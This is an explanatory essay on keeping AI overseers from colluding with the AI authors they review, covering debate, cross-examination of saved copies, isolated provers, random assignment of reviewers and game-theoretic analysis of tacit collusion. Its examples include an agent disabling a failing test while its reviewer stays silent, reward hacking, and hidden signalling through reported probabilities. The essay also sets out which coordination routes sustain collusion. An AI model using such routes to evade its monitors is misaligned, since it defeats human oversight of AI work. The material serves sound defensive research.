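# Denying AI overseers shared context through random assignment and input redaction

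## What the designs are meant to prevent

AI developers and their customers increasingly use one AI system to check another. One model writes a program, an answer or a plan, and a second model reviews it, scores it or argues against it, because people lack the time, and sometimes the expertise, to read everything themselves. This helps only if the second model reports what it finds. If the two models coordinate, the second can keep approving the work, but its approvals give people no information about the work's quality. One family of safeguards limits what the checking model knows about who wrote the work, what happened before, what is at stake and who else is checking, so that the two models have less shared information to use in coordinating.

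In a software company where AI agents (models that use tools and act over many steps) write most of the code, one agent, the *author*, picks up a request, edits the code and submits the change. Another agent, the *overseer*, approves the change or sends it back with objections, and human engineers look only at what the overseer flags. The term "overseer" covers any AI that reviews, scores or argues against another AI's work. Both agents may run on the same model. A company can run as many copies of a model as it can pay for, and each running copy, with its own inputs and memory, is an *instance*. An instance's *context* is everything it can read while it works, such as instructions, history, files and messages. The instance can use only its context and what the model learned in training, and the company decides most of what goes into the context.

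Suppose the author switches off a failing test instead of fixing the bug behind it. The overseer notices but approves the change anyway, and the next day, when they swap roles, the former author returns the favour. This is *collusion*, which means coordination between author and overseer, or among several overseers, that works against the purpose of the check. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) defines it more broadly as "cooperative behavior that is undesired". Under either definition, the purpose of the cooperation matters, because the company wants the pair to cooperate in many ways. For example, it wants the overseer to explain its objection clearly so that the author can fix the bug in one pass. The paper lists how to distinguish useful cooperation from collusion among the open problems.

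### Why opponents might still cooperate

An obvious remedy is to make the two agents opponents. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) develops this idea for question answering. Two agents see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent said the most useful true things. Each debater oversees the other because it wins by exposing a flaw in its opponent's case.

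The proposal depends on the game being *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. The two players therefore have nothing to trade. Suppose the company gives the overseer one point for a flaw it proves and takes one point from the author, and does the reverse when a flawed change goes through unchallenged. The overseer then scores two points less by staying silent about a flaw than by proving it, and the author can compensate the overseer later only by giving up its own points. Irving and colleagues draw the same conclusion for debaters that remember earlier debates. Memory does not change optimal play, because a player in a repeated zero-sum game loses nothing by treating each round separately.

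If the company also cares about speed, it might give both agents a point whenever a change ships, while a proven flaw earns the overseer half a point and the author nothing. Both agents then score higher if the overseer stays silent about a flaw than if it reports one. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) describes this incentive as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". It could arise in a debate if both debaters are rewarded when both answers seem good, or if they are penalized when the debate ends inconclusively. The paper covers this in one paragraph of a list of obstacles and offers no proof, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute. A company that measures its agents by how much software they ship is probably closer to this scheme than to the earlier one.

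Irving and colleagues considered and rejected a departure from zero-sum debate that would reward both debaters whenever both are honest. This might look like an improvement, since training an AI to be as convincing as possible is a little alarming. But nobody has a definition of honesty to use in the reward, so it would go to statements that merely sound honest together, including two lies that agree with each other.

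Zero-sum scoring also has a limit that no choice of points removes. If training leaves both models with some further aim in common, the game between them is not really zero-sum, even if the designer's scoring is. The debate proposal places few limits on shared information that would help in that case. Irving and colleagues suggest running both debaters on the same weights (the numbers that training sets), so that they are evenly matched. They also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations (the intermediate values a network computes on its way to an output), because lies would then be easy to discover. Both ideas make sense if the incentives hold, but if they don't, the designer has paired two copies of one model and let each see the other's workings.

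### Conditions that help and hinder collusion

Another approach is to treat the incentives as doubtful and examine what else colluding parties need. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) applied this approach to question-answering systems far more capable than people, which might answer deceptively in pursuit of goals nobody intended. He listed five conditions that tend to help collusion and five contrasting conditions that tend to disrupt it. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an adaptation he published in his newsletter *AI Prospects* in January 2025, adds a sixth pair, on communication.

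| Tends to help collusion | Tends to disrupt it | Does it concern information? |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | No |
| Collusion works even if some refuse | Collusion fails unless everyone joins | No |
| Similar actors, for example with shared histories and objectives | Diverse actors, with different histories or opposed objectives | Partly: histories do, objectives don't |
| Free communication between any pair (2025) | Communication through limited channels (2025) | Yes |
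| Repeated decisions, with actions all can observe | One-off decisions, with most actions hidden | Yes |
| Common knowledge of these circumstances | Many relevant circumstances not commonly known | Yes |

The code-review company, if set up with the least effort, falls in the left-hand column on every row. Two instances of the same model handle each change, and a bug can get through if just one overseer stays silent. The two instances exchange comments freely, are paired again on the next change, and can look up what the other did last time. Both can infer all of this from the files they are given.

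More overseers would help with the top two rows. If three of them read every change and any one can stop it, the author needs all three to stay silent. The remaining rows are mostly about what each instance knows, and the last concerns common knowledge. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Collusion depends heavily on common knowledge, because an overseer that stays silent in the hope of a favour needs grounds to expect that the author will understand the silence and be able to return the favour. Staying silent is risky for an overseer that doesn't know who the author is, whether the two will meet again, or whether a third reviewer has the same change open.

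Drexler also argues that the disruptive conditions take little extra effort to create, since good engineering tends to produce them anyway. Companies already run fixed models that keep no memory between problems, which turns a long relationship into a series of one-off decisions. They also give each system only the information its task requires.

Economists reached similar conclusions about human cartels. Idowu and colleagues summarise that literature as finding that collusion is easier among a few firms that deal with each other repeatedly and can watch each other's behaviour. Some countermeasures restrict information. In a sealed-bid auction, a cartel member can undercut the agreed price without being detected immediately, which makes the agreement unstable. When the European Commission found that container-shipping companies were signalling future price rises through public announcements,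 it did not fine them but made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to AI. Drexler argues about tendencies, without experiments or an estimate of how much each condition contributes. He also makes the large assumption that designers can control what information reaches the systems during development and use, and much of the practical difficulty is in achieving that control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejects the conclusion outright for very capable systems, which in his view could cooperate by modelling one another. The lists are more useful as a guide to what designers can change than as a guarantee of the results.

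### Five routes to coordination

Any restriction on context has to block a specific way that two instances could match their behaviour. There are five of these *coordination routes*, all familiar from ordinary life.

- *Direct message.* One party tells the other what it intends. Two friends agree by text to meet outside the cinema at seven. In code review the obvious place is the comment thread, though any file that both agents can write to and read would serve.
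- *Shared history.* The parties have dealt with each other before and act on what they learned. Doubles partners who have played together for years know who takes the ball down the middle without calling for it. For two agents the history may be a memory store or a log of earlier reviews.
- *Recognition of the partner.* One party works out who the other is and behaves accordingly. A driver sees a neighbour's car waiting at a junction and waves it through. An overseer might recognise an author from a name on the change, or from the way the code is written.
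- *Shared cue.* Both parties observe the same outside fact and both condition their behaviour on it. At a crossroads one driver stops and the other goes because they can see the same set of traffic lights. Dates and task numbers are visible to author and overseer alike.
- *Similar reasoning without any message.* Each party works out what the other is likely to do and arrives at a matching choice. Two people who lose each other in a department store both walk back to the main entrance.

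The routes can combine, and closing one may leave the others open. For example, an overseer with no memory can still recognise the author's style, or read the date even if it cannot tell who the author is. The first four routes depend on something in the context, which a designer can try to remove. Similar reasoning depends on the models themselves, so emptying the context does not remove it. It is likely to be strongest where author and overseer are instances of the same model.

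Human cartels can collude without exchanging messages. Idowu and colleagues distinguish explicit collusion, which involves meetings or written agreements, from tacit collusion, in which firms watch and match each other's moves. They also describe tacit collusion in a 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues, where independent learning programs set prices in a competitive market and systematically learned to charge more than competition would allow, without communicating or being told to collude. Because the programs faced the same rivals repeatedly, the result is better evidence for coordination through shared history than for the department-store kind.

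### Collusion, bias and shared error

A bug that the overseer should have caught has reached the company's customers. Collusion is only one explanation, and quite possibly not the likeliest.

An overseer may also be biased towards work from its own model or a close relative, giving it higher marks because it recognises the work or because the style is familiar. The author need not do anything in return, or even be able to. This bias would inflate the marks for sound code as well as for faulty code.

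The third explanation is shared error. The author wrote the bug because it misunderstood something, and the overseer passed it because it misunderstands the same thing. The evidence for this explanation is good, and the effect is large. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. By the standard formula, n equally correlated votes are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, where ρ is the correlation. Ten judges at 0.21 are therefore worth 10 / 2.89, or about three and a half independent judges, which is the figure Hossain and colleagues report. In up to 28% of their comparisons, an analysis that ignored the shared errors found one system significantly better than another when a corrected analysis did not.

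The result is starker in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found a mean error correlation of 0.77. By the same formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. The paper contrasts this correlation with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. That contrast should be treated cautiously because the human range comes from earlier literature rather than the same questions, and because chance in an event's outcome affects the errors of all forecasts of that event.

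 The gap between models and people is therefore a rough one, because the human range does not come from those 568 questions.

The causes of the correlation are less clear than the correlation itself. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a grader from another class of automated graders. This could be explained by shared habits from training, overly literal reading of the grading rules, conventions the rules left unstated, or disagreement among the human raters who supplied the reference marks. The data could not separate these explanations.

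In the company's case, two changes to the set-up would help to tell the three explanations apart. If a human writes the same bug in a different style, an overseer with a shared blind spot will miss it again, while a biased one should become stricter. If the author can never return a favour, collusion based on reciprocity has no purpose, but a blind spot or bias would still affect the review. Neither test is conclusive, because an overseer can have both a bias and a blind spot, and two models with a common aim may collude without exchanging favours.

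Collusion, bias and shared mistakes need different remedies. Hiding the author's identity may reduce collusion and bias, but it does nothing about a mistake that both models learned in training. A fresh instance of the same model will overlook the same bug even if it knows neither the author nor the date. To catch such mistakes, the company needs a different model, preferably from a different developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer, and found substantially more agreement between models that share a developer or base architecture. It also found more agreement between models that are individually accurate, so the strongest overseers may also be the most likely to share the author's mistakes.

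## Fresh instances that cannot talk to each other

As a first measure against collusion, the company can start a new copy of the overseer for every check, which is cheaper than using a different model. The procedure for a single code change has four steps.

1. The company starts a new instance of the overseer's model with an empty context.
2. It loads the change, the request behind it, the test results and the review instructions. It leaves out earlier reviews, the comment thread and any other reviewer's verdict.
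3. The instance returns a verdict with its objections, which go to an engineer or an ordinary program and never to another overseer.
4. The company shuts the instance down and deletes its context, including any notes it wrote.

For another opinion, the company repeats the steps with another instance, which gets the same material and no word of the earlier verdict.

Deleting the context stops instances from coordinating through shared history. An author cannot return an overseer's favour the next day, because neither instance exists by then and their successors have no record of the favour. Keeping the instances apart stops them from coordinating through direct messages. A company can easily do one and miss the other. For example, if every new overseer reads a notes file that its predecessors wrote, the instances are fresh but still in contact.

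The design costs little to run. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that a designer can run several copies of a language model or, more cheaply, query the same copy with the earlier messages removed from its context. The larger drawback is that an overseer with no memory cannot spot patterns across cases.

### Questioning an earlier copy

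Fresh copies also let an examiner question a model about its own earlier statements. The idea comes from a group at OpenAI that spent the second half of 2019 testing debate with people in place of AI systems. Debaters who knew physics argued over short puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts, before judges unfamiliar with the physics. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reported in *Writeup* (2020) that dishonest debaters kept evading challenges by being ambiguous.

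In one of their examples, a dishonest debater wants the judge to believe that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If "between" includes 5, both counts are right but the total counts 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, the addition is sound but the count of two is wrong, because only 7 qualifies. The debater can still defend its argument by including 5 when its opponent attacks the count and excluding it when its opponent attacks the addition.

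An honest opponent could ask what "between" means, but the question would use up some of the 250 characters each side has for an argument. The debater answering it would also already know which attack it has to avoid.

Cross-examination takes that knowledge away. Instead of making an argument, a debater may pick any earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer and write a question about it in at most 200 characters. The system then creates a copy of the debater who wrote the text, as that debater was immediately after writing it. The copy has no information from later in the debate and cannot communicate with other copies. It answers in at most 200 characters. The questioner may ask a moderate number of times, such as ten, and choose which answer to show the judge. That question and answer then appear in the transcript in place of the argument, with the name of the debater under examination.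 The judge doesn't see the other questions and answers, so they take none of the judge's time.

The honest debater can ask copies of its opponent, saved just after the primes argument, whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copies cannot tell whether the attack will fall on the count or on the addition, so they cannot pick the answer that avoids it. The honest debater attacks the count if the copies consistently exclude 5, and the addition if they consistently include it. If their answers vary, it shows the judge one that contradicts what its opponent now claims. A dishonest debater therefore has to settle the details of its case when it first makes it, or risk contradicting itself.

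The ambiguity in the physics debates was harder to see. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg floating in a tub, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the remaining ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the trapped air together, the displacement doesn't change. Explaining this to a layperson in 250 characters is difficult, but quoting the debater's own answer about what "the iceberg" means takes one line.

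A copy could also evade the question, for instance by complaining that it is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues expect that this would stop the debater from using the claim, because the opponent can show the judge the evasive answer as soon as the debater relies on it. But they concede that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the current debate and asking it to commit to whether a proposition is true or false. For a language model, this is much the same as restoring an old copy, because its memory of a debate is the text in its context. The technique could also be used in code review. If an AI author says its change "deals with the failing test", an engineer could restore the author as it was when it submitted the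 change and ask whether the test still runs. The restored copy's context would not show that anyone had noticed the disabled test.

### How often separated copies agree

Suppose a dishonest debater has not settled on a reading, and each of *k* separated copies picks one of two readings at random. All of them pick the first with probability (1/2)^k and all pick the second with the same probability, so they agree with probability 2 × (1/2)^k, or 2^(1−k). That is 1/16 for five copies and 1/512 for ten.

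Real copies of one model probably won't split evenly. If each of k copies picks the favoured reading with probability *p*, they all agree with probability p^k + (1−p)^k. At p = 0.9, five copies agree about 59% of the time and ten copies about 35%. A nearly consistent debater takes more questions to expose than one that improvises.

The copies can also follow a rule fixed beforehand, such as "a range always includes its endpoints". They then agree every time, however many the examiner asks. But the rule binds the debater to one reading, which it can't adapt later. The examiner learns that reading from the first answer, and the attack can then target whatever the reading makes false.

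The same arithmetic can hurt an honest debater. If 5% of the debater's copies would give a stray answer to an odd or badly worded question, the chance that at least one of ten copies does so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, and the rule lets the opponent show the judge that answer alone. A commenter on the write-up raised a similar worry about questions so difficult that two honest copies might well answer them differently. Showing the judge all ten answers would help, but it would take more of the judge's time.

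### What isolated provers can establish

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, has an exact version of this advantage. In an *interactive proof*, a *verifier* with limited computing power questions a much more powerful *prover* that it does not trust. The verifier must accept true claims and reject false ones with high probability, whatever the prover does.

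With one prover, the verifier can check every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. With two or more provers that cannot communicate, the verifier can check every problem in NEXP. A problem is in NEXP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer could verify line by line, though the proof may be exponentially long. For a problem of size 100, that could mean around 2^100 lines, too many for anyone to read. NEXP contains PSPACE, and theorists believe, but have not proved, that it is larger.

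Two provers produce this gain only if they are isolated from each other. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) compares protocols for AI systems and places ordinary debate, where both debaters read everything, in PSPACE, the same class as a protocol with a single prover. A protocol with two isolated provers reaches NEXP.

The reason resembles the argument for cross-examination. A verifier facing an enormous proof can ask for a few lines chosen at random. A lone prover hears every question, so it can make up each line to fit its earlier answers without having a complete proof. The verifier therefore asks a second, isolated prover for one of the same lines. The second prover doesn't know what the first was asked, so the two can be sure of matching only if both read from one complete proof that they settled beforehand. If the claim is false, that proof contains an error, and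 the proof format spreads the error's effects so widely that a small random sample is likely to reveal it. A saved copy of a debater can serve as such a document, since it is fixed when the system saves it and can be consulted one line at a time. Barnes and colleagues offer a proof that cross-examination lifts debate from PSPACE to NEXP.

The result is relevant to collusion because the provers may share so much. In Hammond and Adam-Day's version, they have the same goal and may agree on a joint strategy and a common source of random numbers before the questioning starts. The verifier has to withstand every such pair, so it does not need the provers to be rivals, which zero-sum scoring may not be able to guarantee.

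These guarantees cover only problems with exact mathematical definitions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the main theorems about interactive proofs fail once a computation can consult a black box. Human judgement is such a black box, and it is needed to decide whether a contract is fair or a program is easy to maintain. Their protocols recover efficient checking for these tasks by making two provers compete, which brings back the assumption that the provers really are opponents.

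Where that assumption holds, cross-examination greatly reduces the work of checking. One debater writes out a whole computation, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the verifier checks only that place. The number of appeals to human judgement stays constant however long the computation is. The verifier's working time grows with the length of a single appeal multiplied by the logarithm of the number of steps, whereas in the corresponding protocol without cross-examination it grows with the amount of memory the computation uses.

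Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use isolated copies to draw lots fairly. In one example, a debater reviews studies of caffeine and learning and estimates a probability of 3/4 that human raters would find a clear flaw in a particular study. The protocol then has to draw "flaw" or "no flaw" with those odds, but a debater making the draw itself could pick whichever result suited it. To prevent this, each debater gets a number between 0 and 1 from an isolated copy of its opponent, and the protocol adds the two numbers and keeps the fractional part. The result is random as long as one number is truly random and independent of the other. Isolation makes the numbers independent, because neither copy can see the other's number before giving its own.

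### What contact is worth: the CHSH game

The CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, measures how much two players gain from communicating when they have already agreed on everything they can. A referee tosses a coin for each player to decide whether to hand them a card marked 0 or 1. Each player sees only their own card and answers 0 or 1. The players win by giving different answers if both cards show 1, and by giving the same answer otherwise.

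| Cards | Answers that win | If both always answer 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | The same | Win |
| 0 and 1 | The same | Win |
| 1 and 0 | The same | Win |
| 1 and 1 | Different | Lose |

The players can agree beforehand always to answer 0, which wins three times out of four, and no plan does better. A plan fixes four answers, since each player needs one for a 0 and one for a 1. To win on the first three rows of the table, the players have to make all four answers the same, and then they lose on the last row. A shared list of random numbers doesn't help, because it only lets the players switch between plans that each win at most 3/4 of the time. If Bob could learn Ann's card, they could win every round.

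Isolated players win ten independent rounds in a row with probability at most (3/4)^10, or about 5.6%. Over twenty rounds, the limit is about 0.3%. These limits apply only when the rounds are played one after another. If the referee hands over the cards for two rounds at once, the best plan wins both in 10 of the 16 possible combinations, compared with at most 9 in 16 when the rounds are played separately. An examiner questioning separated copies is therefore better off asking one question at a time.

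A company could use the game to check whether its instances are isolated from each other. If two instances that should be separate win clearly more than 75% of many rounds, they have a channel between them. Players who share entangled quantum particles can win about 85% without communicating, but language models on ordinary servers don't have such particles. A score of 75% or less is little evidence that the instances are isolated, since they may have a channel and not be using it.

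### What isolation leaves open

Separated copies cannot react to what another copy was asked, but they can still follow a strategy fixed in advance, because they share everything they learned in training. They may also make the same choice without a prior strategy, by reasoning alike. If training has left a model inclined to approve work with a particular kind of fault, every fresh instance has the same inclination. Cross-examining the instances would find no contradiction, because they would all give the same answers. The company would have to find the inclination by testing, for example by planting known faults and recording which ones the instances let pass.

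Some of the theory behind cross-examination relies on this likeness. In Barnes and colleagues' argument for the NEXP result, the honest debater can predict how copies of its opponent will answer, because both debaters are copies of one model and have the same information. A commenter objected that two copies may work on different parts of a problem and end up with different information. One reply was that the debaters could share internal activations as well as weights, much as Irving and colleagues had suggested. This has the same drawback as before if both debaters are dishonest.

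Training under these rules could also be unstable. A debater has an incentive to be unpredictable to the copy that opposes it and predictable to the copies that will answer for it under cross-examination. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where teammates lose unless they choose the same move. All four players are copies, and neither team can coordinate in secret, so any reasoning a player uses to predict a teammate's move is also available to their opponents. The researchers believed that this game has no equilibrium, meaning that under any set of strategies, at least one player would want to switch.

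Cross-examination also fails when the copy doesn't know the answer. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano report that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. Their simplified example uses a very large number that is known to have prime factors, although nobody has found them. A debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. One of those claims must be false, but neither debater can say which, and neither can a saved copy. The NEXP result avoids this problem by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters have realistic limits, the judge can trust only claims the debaters could have verified with their own computing power, roughly those whose full proof is short enough to write out.

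Even if the copies never exchange messages, they are still connected when one reads a transcript that another wrote. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analysed a protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues in which a debater reports a probability at each step. Because the protocol has to tolerate small inaccuracies, the debater can vary its reports slightly without affecting who wins, and those variations can carry information unrelated to the question. Each round may reveal very little, but Holland and colleagues show that the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose an additional check for discrepancies that persist across rounds, which limits how much the debater can vary its reports but does not guarantee that no information gets through. The analysis is mathematical and does not establish whether any existing model behaves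 this way.

### Tests with people and with models

The first trials of cross-examination used people, who cannot be saved and restored, so Barnes and colleagues tried to reproduce the incentives in other ways. In one version, a debater who got an unexpected answer could take the debate back to the disputed statement, have the opponent commit to a meaning and replay from there. This depends on good faith, since a losing player could go back indefinitely. In another version, each debater would have a partner who waits outside, comes in to read the debate only up to the disputed statement, and then answers the question. The group had not tested this version when it published the rules. It wrote that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" but gave no success rates with and without it. A year later, in 2021, Barnes told Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that the ability to question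 past copies had made the whole mechanism feel a lot more promising.

Hammond and Adam-Day tested isolated provers using language models, on a task close to the code-review example. They took Python programs that people had written to solve coding problems and had a model insert a subtle bug into half of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o played the provers, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini played the verifier, which had to decide whether each program met its specification. The protocol gives both provers the objective of getting the program accepted whether or not it works, so the pair is a reasonable stand-in for a colluding author and overseer. All the models trained on their own earlier attempts for eight rounds.

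With two isolated provers, the verifier was about 11% more accurate than one trained alone. A single prover gave about the same improvement, so isolation added little on average. It helped more in the worst cases. Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test item ten times and counted the items that the verifier got wrong every time, and the protocol with two isolated provers had the fewest of these. That advantage may depend on the training method. When they changed the method to stabilise training, every protocol improved on this measure, and ordinary debate did particularly well.

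In a simpler task, judging whether two networks of points and lines had the same structure, training improved performance only under the single-prover protocol. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this partly to the greater difficulty of learning with several provers. The evidence from trained models that isolation helps is therefore encouraging but thin, and those models are now well behind the frontier.

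Recent work on debate at Google DeepMind has focused on training rather than separation. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton train one model to solve mathematics problems while another criticises its solutions before an AI judge. Training against the judge alone led to *reward hacking*, in which the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the true answers. The critic reads the solution before it replies and the judge sees the full transcript, so the protocol does not examine separated copies. Its protection against collusion comes from starting with models that Brown-Cohen and Kenton consider not misaligned enough to collude. They warn that models already somewhat misaligned "could easily collude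 in the debate to fool the judge".

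## Assigning overseers at random

Fresh instances can't spot patterns across cases, so the company may prefer overseers that keep their memories. Deleting memory also doesn't prevent the author from knowing, while it writes, which overseer will read the result. Random assignment helps with both problems. The company keeps a pool of overseers and picks one at random for each case, so the author can't prepare for a particular overseer and rarely meets the same one twice.

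For a single code change, the procedure has five steps.

1. The author submits the change, and the system locks it against further edits.
2. A program that neither agent can read or influence draws one or more overseers from the pool, using a random number it generates at that moment.
3. The drawn overseers review the change. The author doesn't learn which ones they are, and they don't learn who wrote the change or who else is reading it.
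4. The verdict goes back to the author without a name. The record of who reviewed what goes into a log that only human engineers can open.
5. For the next change, the program draws again from the whole pool.

The last step gives the company *rotation*, meaning that partners keep changing. Rotation is weaker when it isn't random. If overseer A takes Mondays and overseer B takes Tuesdays, the partners change regularly, but an author that prefers B can wait until Tuesday.

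The program has to draw the overseer after the author submits the change. If it draws when the author starts work and the author learns the result, the author can tailor the change to what that overseer tends to miss, and the two have hours to make contact instead of seconds. With a late draw, the author has to submit one fixed change that could go to anyone in the pool.

An agent can also sometimes predict its overseer even when the draw happens late. Software often derives a "random" choice from a value such as the task number, so that engineers can reproduce the assignment when debugging. An agent that knows the rule and can read the task number can then work out its overseer as soon as it receives the task. Using a fresh random number prevents this, and engineers can log the number in case they need to reconstruct the draw.

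Over many changes, disclosing which overseer was drawn rebuilds the shared history that rotation was supposed to break up, even if each disclosure comes after the verdict is final. An author that learns which overseer let its bad change through knows which agent to favour in return. Withholding names helps only as long as the agents can't recognise each other in some other way, such as by style.

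### How much several draws help

Suppose a share *q* of the pool would go along with a bad change. The company draws *k* overseers independently, and any one of them can stop the change. The change gets through only if all of them go along with it, which has probability q^k. If 30% of the pool would go along and the company draws three overseers, the probability is 0.3^3, or 2.7%.

| Share of the pool that goes along | 1 draw | 2 draws | 3 draws | 5 draws |
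|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 30% | 30% | 9% | 2.7% | 0.24% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% |

The improvement depends on each overseer having a veto. If two approvals out of three are enough, the bad change gets through when exactly two overseers approve it (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 18.9%) or when all three do (2.7%). The total is 21.6%, not much better than the 30% for a single overseer. However, the veto also holds up more good work. If each overseer wrongly objects to 5% of sound changes, three overseers with a veto hold up 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of them.

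Resubmission can undo most of the gain. If the author can resubmit a rejected change and get three new overseers each time, the chance that some panel lets it through rises from 2.7% on the first attempt to about 50% over 25 attempts. The company can prevent this by keeping the first panel's objections attached to the change until an engineer clears them.

The formula also assumes the draws are independent, which is doubtful for a pool of clones, since either all of them or none may go along. In that extreme case, the probability stays at 30% no matter how many clones the company draws.

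A purely random draw also has the drawback of ignoring differences in skill. Say a change touches the database, and the four overseers in the pool would catch a typical database bug with probability 90%, 80%, 50% and 40%. Always picking the best one gives 90%, but then the author knows who it will be. A uniform draw gives an average of 65%. A compromise is to cap the probability of any one pairing. With a cap of one half, the program picks between the two best overseers with equal probability, which gives 85%. An author that has an arrangement with the best overseer is then assigned that overseer only half the time. In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (2020), Jecmen and colleagues proposed caps of this kind for academic conferences, where a reviewer may try to be assigned a friend's paper.

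### What a favour is worth between strangers

An overseer might go along by temperament, as assumed so far, or because it expects something in return. The standard game-theory model of the second case is the *repeated prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose two agents review each other's work in every round, and each has cut a corner. Each can keep silent about the other's fault or report it, and scores as follows.

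| | The other keeps silent | The other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Keep silent | 3 | 0 |
| Report | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, an agent scores more by reporting, whatever the other agent does, which suits the company. But both agents would prefer mutual silence, at 3 points each, to mutual reporting, at 1 point each. Game theorists call silence "cooperation" and reporting "defection" because they describe the moves from the players' point of view. The company wants to prevent this cooperation.

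Repetition makes silence possible. Let δ, the *discount factor*, be the probability that another round follows the current one. Both agents keep silent until one reports the other, and after that they report each other for good. An agent that reports now gains 2 points at once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so silence holds if

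2 ≤ 2 × δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/2.

Now put the agents in a pool of *N* and pair them at random in each round. They still recognise each other, and each retaliates only against agents that have reported it. Reporting a partner still gains 2 points, but it costs 2 points only in the rounds when the same two meet again, and in any later round the chance of that is 1/(N − 1). The condition becomes

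2 ≤ 2 × δ/((1 − δ)(N − 1)), which means δ ≥ (N − 1)/N.

For a pool of 100, the threshold is 0.99. Both results follow from the requirement that the two agents expect to meet at least once more. A fixed pair satisfies this if it expects two rounds in total, while agents in a pool of 100 must expect a hundred.

The company can therefore weaken personal retaliation by enlarging the pool or by retiring agents sooner. If it retires agents after 20 reviews on average, δ is 0.95, and the threshold can't be reached with any pool of more than 20.

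### Punishment that spreads

A group can also enforce silence without personal retaliation. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gives an example of a community that sustains cooperation even though each member knows only what has happened to them. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) extends the result to players who cannot recognise their opponents. In both cases, players avoid defecting because defection is contagious.

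Under contagion, every agent in the code-review pool would keep silent until a partner reported it, and from then on would report everyone it met. Suppose agent A reports agent B. In the next round A and B each report a new partner, so up to four agents are now reporting. The number nearly doubles each round until reporting agents start meeting each other. In a pool of 100 it takes at least seven rounds to reach everyone, since 2⁷ is 128. By then hardly anyone keeps silent about A's faults, even though nobody knows that A started the reporting.

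Because the spread is exponential, a larger pool offers much less protection than the earlier formula implied. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of this literature, explains that the patience required for contagion grows only with the logarithm of the pool's size. With the scores above, an agent that starts reporting in a pool of 100 meets about six silent partners before reporting spreads to the others. This puts the patience threshold at roughly 0.9, far below the 0.99 for personal retaliation. Agents that expect about ten rounds could therefore keep each other silent through contagion.

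Contagion is harder to sustain than it looks, because an agent that someone has just reported might do better by staying silent, to slow the spread and keep profiting from partners who haven't heard yet. If agents reason like that, the threat of contagion isn't credible. Ellison's solution was to make the punishment milder, for example by letting cooperation restart on a random signal that everyone can see, or by tying the punishment to the calendar so that an outbreak affects only some periods. Both versions use a shared cue, and a company can withhold at least some of those cues.

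Contagion also depends on memory, since B has to carry its experience into its next review. If the company deletes B's context first, B's successor starts out silent, so the contagion stops and A loses nothing by reporting. Random assignment therefore works well with fresh instances, because random pairing slows personal retaliation when agents keep their memories, and deleting the memories prevents contagion. A shared notes file could undo the deletion, and so could further training on past reviews, since the weights would then carry the experience forward.

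A public record can replace memory altogether. Wolitzky describes how buyers and sellers on eBay, who often meet only once, keep each other honest through ratings that later partners can read. The same mechanism could stabilise collusion. If the company publishes each overseer's approval rate where authors can see it, even authors who have never dealt with an overseer can learn that it is lenient. Ratings can also be used to intimidate. Wolitzky cites evidence from 2006 and 2007 that eBay sellers often rated buyers just after the buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were bad. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from rating buyers, probably for this reason. A company that lets authors score their overseers risks the same retaliation.

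#### A few overseers that always report

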